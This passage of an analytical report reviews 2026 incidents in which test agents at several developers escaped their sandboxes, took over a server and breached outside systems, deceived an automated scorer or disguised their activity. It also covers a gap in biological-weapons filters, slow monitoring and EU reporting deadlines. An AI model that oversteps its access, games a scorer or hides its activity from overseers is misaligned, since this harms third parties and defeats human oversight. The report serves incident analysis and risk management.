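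AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test. It is also introducing live monitoring, checking that tasks can be solved as intended and auditing earlier tests for similar behaviour.

The incidents at all three organisations have something in common. OpenAI's agents were stuck on tasks that no model had solved. Two of Anthropic's models could not reach their intended targets, and a third had been unable to abandon its task. In some of AISI's runs, badly written instructions led the agent to think that no permitted solution existed. One general scenario would have covered them all: an agent that cannot finish its task in the intended way tries whatever other systems it can reach. That would also describe the invented water-company agent whose update kept failing a safety check, so the scenario belongs in inventories for ordinary use as well as for cyber tests. (It isn't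 the whole explanation, because some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.)

### Eleven months without biological filters

A safeguard can fail without any model misbehaving. Anthropic first released models with classifiers against biological weapons requests in May 2025, but until April 2026 the classifiers did not cover the platforms where contractors chat with its models and rate the answers. According to The Next Web's account of Anthropic's August risk report, about 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced some 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging.

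The underlying risk was among the most prominent in Anthropic's inventory, but in its February 2026 risk report Anthropic had not considered the contractor platforms as a place where it could arise. The companies that supplied the contractors often did too little screening to stop even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about, and Anthropic thinks such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of them. The inventory also lacked an affordance, access to a model without its filters.

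Anthropic later used a Claude model to search the conversations. The model flagged 1,197 as high-risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and most of the rest from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk. That conclusion is plausible, but it depends on how many dangerous conversations the search missed.

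After finding the gap, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". It also said that other undiscovered problems of this kind were now more likely. The second conclusion seems right, because if a fault can last eleven months at a company that tracks this risk closely, the absence of known faults elsewhere is weak evidence that there are none.

Contractors also exploited a separate flaw on the same platforms to use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview without its biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and blocked the access the same day. A scenario about contractors with unfiltered access would have covered both events.

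### Monitoring and near misses

Under the *Code of Practice*, risk analysis includes post-market monitoring, which means collecting evidence about a model after its release. Developers can gather user feedback, offer anonymous reporting channels, pay people to find faults, study usage records in ways that protect privacy, and watch public forums for signs of abuse. If the results undermine the argument that a risk is acceptable, the developer must update its report to the AI Office.

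The term "post-market" is a little misleading about where to look for incidents. The agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all misbehaved during testing, so a developer that monitored only its customers would have missed all of these incidents. One of the main models involved was never intended for release.

Even with monitoring, organisations often took months to recognise what had happened.

| Event | Began | Recognised |
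|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' message board | 12 May 2026 | Late May by one team; after 19 July by those leading the security response |
| Breach of Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | 20 July by OpenAI, four days after Hugging Face announced an attack |
| Anthropic's first three test incidents | April 2026 at the earliest | 24 July |
| Anthropic's fourth test incident | January 2026 | August |
| AISI's live-internet actions | 25 July 2026 | 28 July |
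| Missing biological classifiers | May 2025 | By April 2026 |

Developers could not rely on victims to alert them to incidents. When Anthropic tried to contact the organisations its models had breached, it could reach only two, and neither had noticed the breach.

Near misses offer an earlier chance to learn, but only if somebody recognises them. On 8 May, an OpenAI agent with a spreadsheet task that required the internet tried and failed to get online through the package server. Other agents succeeded on 26 May. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to the cyber test and its message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over the server. The responders removed the credentials, blocked the flaws and rebuilt the server. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back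 on the internet a day later.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The company accepts that, with hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response. Its staff fixed the faults they found, but they treated each event only as a server flaw, when it was also evidence about the agents. An agent that looks for a way out of its sandbox will probably look for another when the first is closed.

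OpenAI concluded that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. Its new protocol will specify which behaviours staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and who may stop the activity.

A developer can learn more from a near miss by recording what the model was trying to do, what it could reach, and what stopped it. The developer can then describe the scenario in general terms and ask what would have happened without whatever stopped it. In AISI's case, one cautious person stopped the malicious code, so the scenario should include a hurried maintainer who approves it, because AISI describes the margin between failure and success as sometimes narrow.

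### The Code's reporting deadlines

Signatories of the Code must report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where relevant, to national authorities. The deadline for the first report depends on the harm:

| Type of harm | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights elsewhere | 5 days |
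| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. Updates are due at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report is due within 60 days after that. A cyber breach has a shorter deadline than a death because an attack can still be spreading while the developer investigates.

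The five-day deadline would fit the breach of Hugging Face best. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, so a first report would have been due by 25 July. The *Code of Practice* covers serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which suggests that incidents during testing count. It is less clear how the reporting duty applies to a research model that a company never puts on the market.

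The deadlines don't address slow detection. Anthropic discovered its January incident about seven months later, and a five-day period would have started only then. The deadlines also don't apply to near misses, because these have not caused a serious incident. The eleven months without biological classifiers might never have led to a report, because Anthropic found no harm.

Both kinds of event should still affect the inventory, because the Code requires developers to consider accidents and near misses. Either can also be grounds for updating the report on a model already on the market. If the AI Office passed on the lessons from confidential reports, other developers could add the scenario to their inventories before the same thing happened to them. They now depend largely on voluntary publication, which worked well in July, when one company's disclosure led another to find incidents that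 nobody had noticed.

### What incident data leave out

Public databases depend heavily on what journalists cover. The OECD's incident monitor labels news stories with the help of AI. Its entry *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* classifies Anthropic's August risk report as a "hazard", a plausible source of future harm. The entry's AI-generated summary covers the unreleased Model 2 and the rise in risk but not the missing biological filters. The Next Web notes that most press coverage had also led with the misalignment rating.

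A database entry can also preserve an early, incomplete explanation. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) places the breaches between April and July and attributes them to misconfigured test environments. Anthropic's later assessment added the January incident and the two forms of misalignment. Anyone who counted causes from the database entry would record an operational fault and no misaligned behaviour. Databases are useful for finding cases, but developers should read the first-hand reports before changing a scenario.

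First-hand reports also have gaps. Anthropic's first review missed the records that contained the fourth incident. Its second review covered about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious, but the first stage looked for signs of internet access, so the result provides little evidence about misbehaviour that did not involve the internet.

Outside investigators also depend on the developer for access. Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days, and Greenblatt notes that OpenAI defined the period in scope as 7 to 13 July. The warning signs in May and June fell outside that period. According to The Decoder, METR has called for deeper investigations in which outsiders could run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Its agreement with Anthropic partly meets this request, giving METR an initial eight weeks, with the possibility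 of more, and access to records from outside the incident period.

It is also hard to know how well incidents in testing predict behaviour in ordinary use. The testers had switched off safeguards and told the models to attack something. OpenAI found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software it uses in its products. But customers run far more tasks than testers do. If, to use invented figures, an agent overstepped in one of every 1,000 test runs and one of every 100,000 customer tasks, 10,000 test runs would produce about ten incidents and 50 million customer tasks about 500. The real number could be far lower, because most customer tasks offer much less incentive to overstep than a cyber test. A developer should estimate how often its customers give agents impossible tasks along with wide access before dismissing the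 test incidents as irrelevant.

None of these events resembles the worst scenarios in the inventories. Nobody released a pathogen, and Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to evade oversight. OpenAI's agents tried to deceive the automated scorer, but OpenAI saw little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. AISI's agent did disguise its activity from people, but it was caught because it did so clumsily.

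A model that concealed a long-term goal well would leave fewer incident records than one that concealed it badly, and a first successful biological attack might happen without a smaller incident beforehand. Developers can therefore use an incident to add a scenario or raise an estimate, but a year without known incidents is a poor reason to remove a scenario that would be hard to detect or that they would expect only once in several decades.
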